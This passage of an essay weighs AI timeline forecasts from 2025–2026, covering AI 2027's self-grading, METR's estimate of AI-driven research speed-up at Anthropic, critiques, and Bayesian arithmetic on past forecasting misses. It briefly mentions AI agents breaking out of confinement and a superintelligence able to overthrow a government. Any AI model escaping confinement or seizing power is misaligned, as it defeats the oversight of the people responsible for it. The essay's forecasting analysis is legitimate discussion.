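The move to later dates made the news, with the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoting Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. His personal date for automated coding was earlier than the one in the headlines, so the table shows his April revision starting from late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced that revision and noted that the group had promised to revise in both directions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but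 felt more confident in their methods.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were surprised by an estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the boldest version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

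They then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher:

- extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, which gives July or September 2027;
- extending the speed-ups that AI company employees report in their own work, which gives mid-2028;
- extending Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI does, which gives late 2027;
- keeping only those runs of their August model that match the new estimate, which gives a median of February 2027.

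All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

Others have also shortened their forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year.

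Erdil, the best-known forecaster with a later date, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in the podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's expectations for 2027 are easier to test than either man's long-range date. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and to control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

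### How *AI 2027* has scored so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numbers in their own scenario with what had happened and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised that estimate to about 75%.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
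| OpenAI's revenue running at $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| AI agents for everyday errands, with few regular users | Correct |
| AI speeding up software research | Behind schedule |

Progress at 65% of the forecast pace is a much better result than any of the dated assembler forecasts achieved, and a smaller delay than many of Burch's ordinary predictions suffered. But the forecasters graded their own work, as Kurzweil did, and the curve on their published graph contained an error. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can do was slightly ahead of what their model implied, but only 66% as fast as that curve. To their credit, they reported both figures.

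At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February 2026 they thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more realistic. By their own measure, AI's speed-up of research was behind the scenario in February, but in November they estimated it was five months ahead. Either AI research accelerated sharply in those nine months, or the measure is too unreliable to support a date.

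Kokotajlo also published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* rates it as excellent. The misses it lists include American limits on chip exports to China, which he forecast for mid-2024, and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which he forecast for 2025. Both came in late 2022, and few of the 1990s forecasts were wrong by being too late. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so an outsider might have been stricter.

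### Evidence the Extropians did not have

Moravec could measure computer power, but he had no graph of what AI could do. METR now publishes one, based on how long a set of programming and research tasks takes skilled people. It shows the length of task at which each AI model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days in 2025. That is roughly a threefold increase per year at the first rate and more than sixfold at the second. Greenblatt still thought progress in 2025 had been slower than the fastest path he had considered plausible.

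ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every 135 days, such an error would move a forecast date by only about five months. An error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power could move his date by several years.

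However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Nor does the trend give a date by itself. Lifland and his co-authors admitted in August that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. Today's graph is better than Moravec's, but forecasters still have to decide which point on it matters, which is the gap Hanson found in Moravec's argument in 1998.

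Investment is also on a different scale. Patel expects total investment in AI equipment and data centres to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade, according to the introduction to his interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026). More important, this money pays for the technology people are forecasting, whereas government spending on nanotechnology did not pay for the kind that had been forecast. AI companies openly aim to automate AI research, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yudkowsky's 2010 date was also a target, but Altman has far more money and a product that already does part of the job.

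Patel relies mainly on what AI can already do. He cites Anthropic's report that its AI, Claude, "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. He also thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has done best at, because a researcher can try an idea and measure whether it works. AI hasn't shown that it can invent important new theories, but Patel doubts that AI research needs many. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he agreed that existing models can't do all office work. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than other office work.

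In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues would have waited for certain warning signs before worrying about an AI takeover, such as AI agents breaking out of confinement or AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. Aaronson objects to people who choose a new sign each time an old one appears. It is fair to hold sceptics to the signs they once named, just as it is fair to hold Kurzweil to his 2029 date. But the signs show only that AI has come a long way, not whether the rest will take one year or fifteen.

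### One report behind many forecasts

The forecasts of November 2026 are much less independent than they look. Lifland and his colleagues call the METR report the biggest single influence on their new dates. Patel cites it first among his evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards earlier automation of AI research because of it, and moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the report moved many people to earlier dates. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay.

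Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

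Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR, then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives several reasons:

- Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, one model implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.
- Employees told Anthropic in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, which Tadepalli finds implausible.
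- When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast.
- Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals in public models, although its own research automation looks less advanced than METR's picture of Anthropic.

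He also argues that the report covers only the automation of AI research, not whether automated research would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field. People who expect a long wait usually think this second step is the harder one, because AI would need data from outside AI research. METR's estimate gives them little reason to change their minds. The 35–65% forecast depends on both steps, so it is more vulnerable to this objection than the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

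### Which of the old errors are visible?

The 2025 metrics advanced at 65 to 75% of the predicted pace, so those forecasts were too early, but the largest recent surprise was faster progress than forecast. If AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the boldest August model gets a Brier score of at least 0.92 for that event, about as bad as Yudkowsky's score for nanotechnology. One event is weak evidence, and METR's range allows for a total speed-up of only 1.3 times. Still, it suggests that the model's range was too narrow, an error that recurs throughout the older record, though this time it made the forecasters too cautious.

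The forecast that automated research will lead to superintelligence resembles the old belief that AI and nanotechnology would soon produce each other. In both cases, forecasters can explain why one development should lead to the other, but they have never seen it happen. The current forecast is stronger because AI already contributes to AI research, while no assembler ever contributed to research on AI or nanotechnology.

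Neglect of politics and regulation is less of a problem, because Lifland and his colleagues say that their dates assume no substantial slowdown. But this assumption makes the forecast harder to score, because a missed date won't clearly count against it if companies or governments slow AI down.

Commitment could also bias the dates, because the same forecasters want an industry-wide pause and an early date makes one more urgent. Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people have moved so readily in one direction. However, the group published later dates in 2025, even though that weakened its case. The hope of escaping death explains very little here, since anyone of working age can expect to be alive in 2030 and many of these forecasters fear the outcome. The joke about AI always being twenty years away doesn't fit either, because Kokotajlo's expected wait has shrunk from several years to about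 one.

Short deadlines make today's AI forecasts easier to test but don't guarantee that they are right. In his first list, Burch forecast less than two years ahead, and Finney was still correct to reject most of the inventions on it.

### How far should the old misses move anyone?

Suppose someone begins with even odds that a community's way of forecasting is reliable. Suppose also that reliable forecasters miss a nanotechnology date 40% of the time, while unreliable ones miss it 90% of the time. These numbers are invented. After one miss, the chance that the method is reliable is

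(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Now suppose an AI date from the same community looks right, and that reliable forecasters would manage this 50% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. The chance becomes

(0.31 × 0.5) / (0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.2) ≈ 0.53

The one success slightly outweighs the one failure. But saying the AI forecast "looks right" is generous in December 2026, because the main AI dates are still unresolved. If the AI date proves wrong, the estimate is 22%. Someone who gives it a 60% chance of proving right should settle between the two outcomes, at about 40%.

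The answer depends heavily on which past forecasts belong in the reference class, and on how many separate pieces of evidence they make.

| What the person counts | Chance that the method is reliable |
|---|---|
| One nanotechnology miss | 31% |
| One nanotechnology miss and one AI success | 53% |
| One AI success, with nanotechnology left out as a different subject | 71% |
| Five nanotechnology misses as separate evidence, and one AI success | 4% |
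| One nanotechnology miss, and three AI successes as separate evidence | 87% |

The last two rows are mistaken because they count forecasts separately even though those in each group shared their sources. Counting each group once brings both rows back to 53%. Choosing between 31%, 53% and 71% is harder, because it depends on whether skill at forecasting assemblers is evidence of skill at forecasting AI. It probably is, a little. Someone who thinks nanotechnology was so hard to forecast that even reliable forecasters would have missed the date 80% of the time should end up at 69% after the AI success.

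These figures describe trust in a method, and a reader still has to turn them into a chance that AI arrives on time. Take a forecast of 50% for AI that beats top experts before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Suppose the true chance is 50% if the method is reliable and 10% if it isn't. With 53% trust in the method, the overall chance is

0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.1 ≈ 0.31

With 31% trust, the final answer is 22%, so the AI success changes it by only nine percentage points. If other evidence, such as AI's recent results in mathematics, already justifies a 30% chance without these forecasters, the two answers are 41% and 36%, and the old record makes even less difference.
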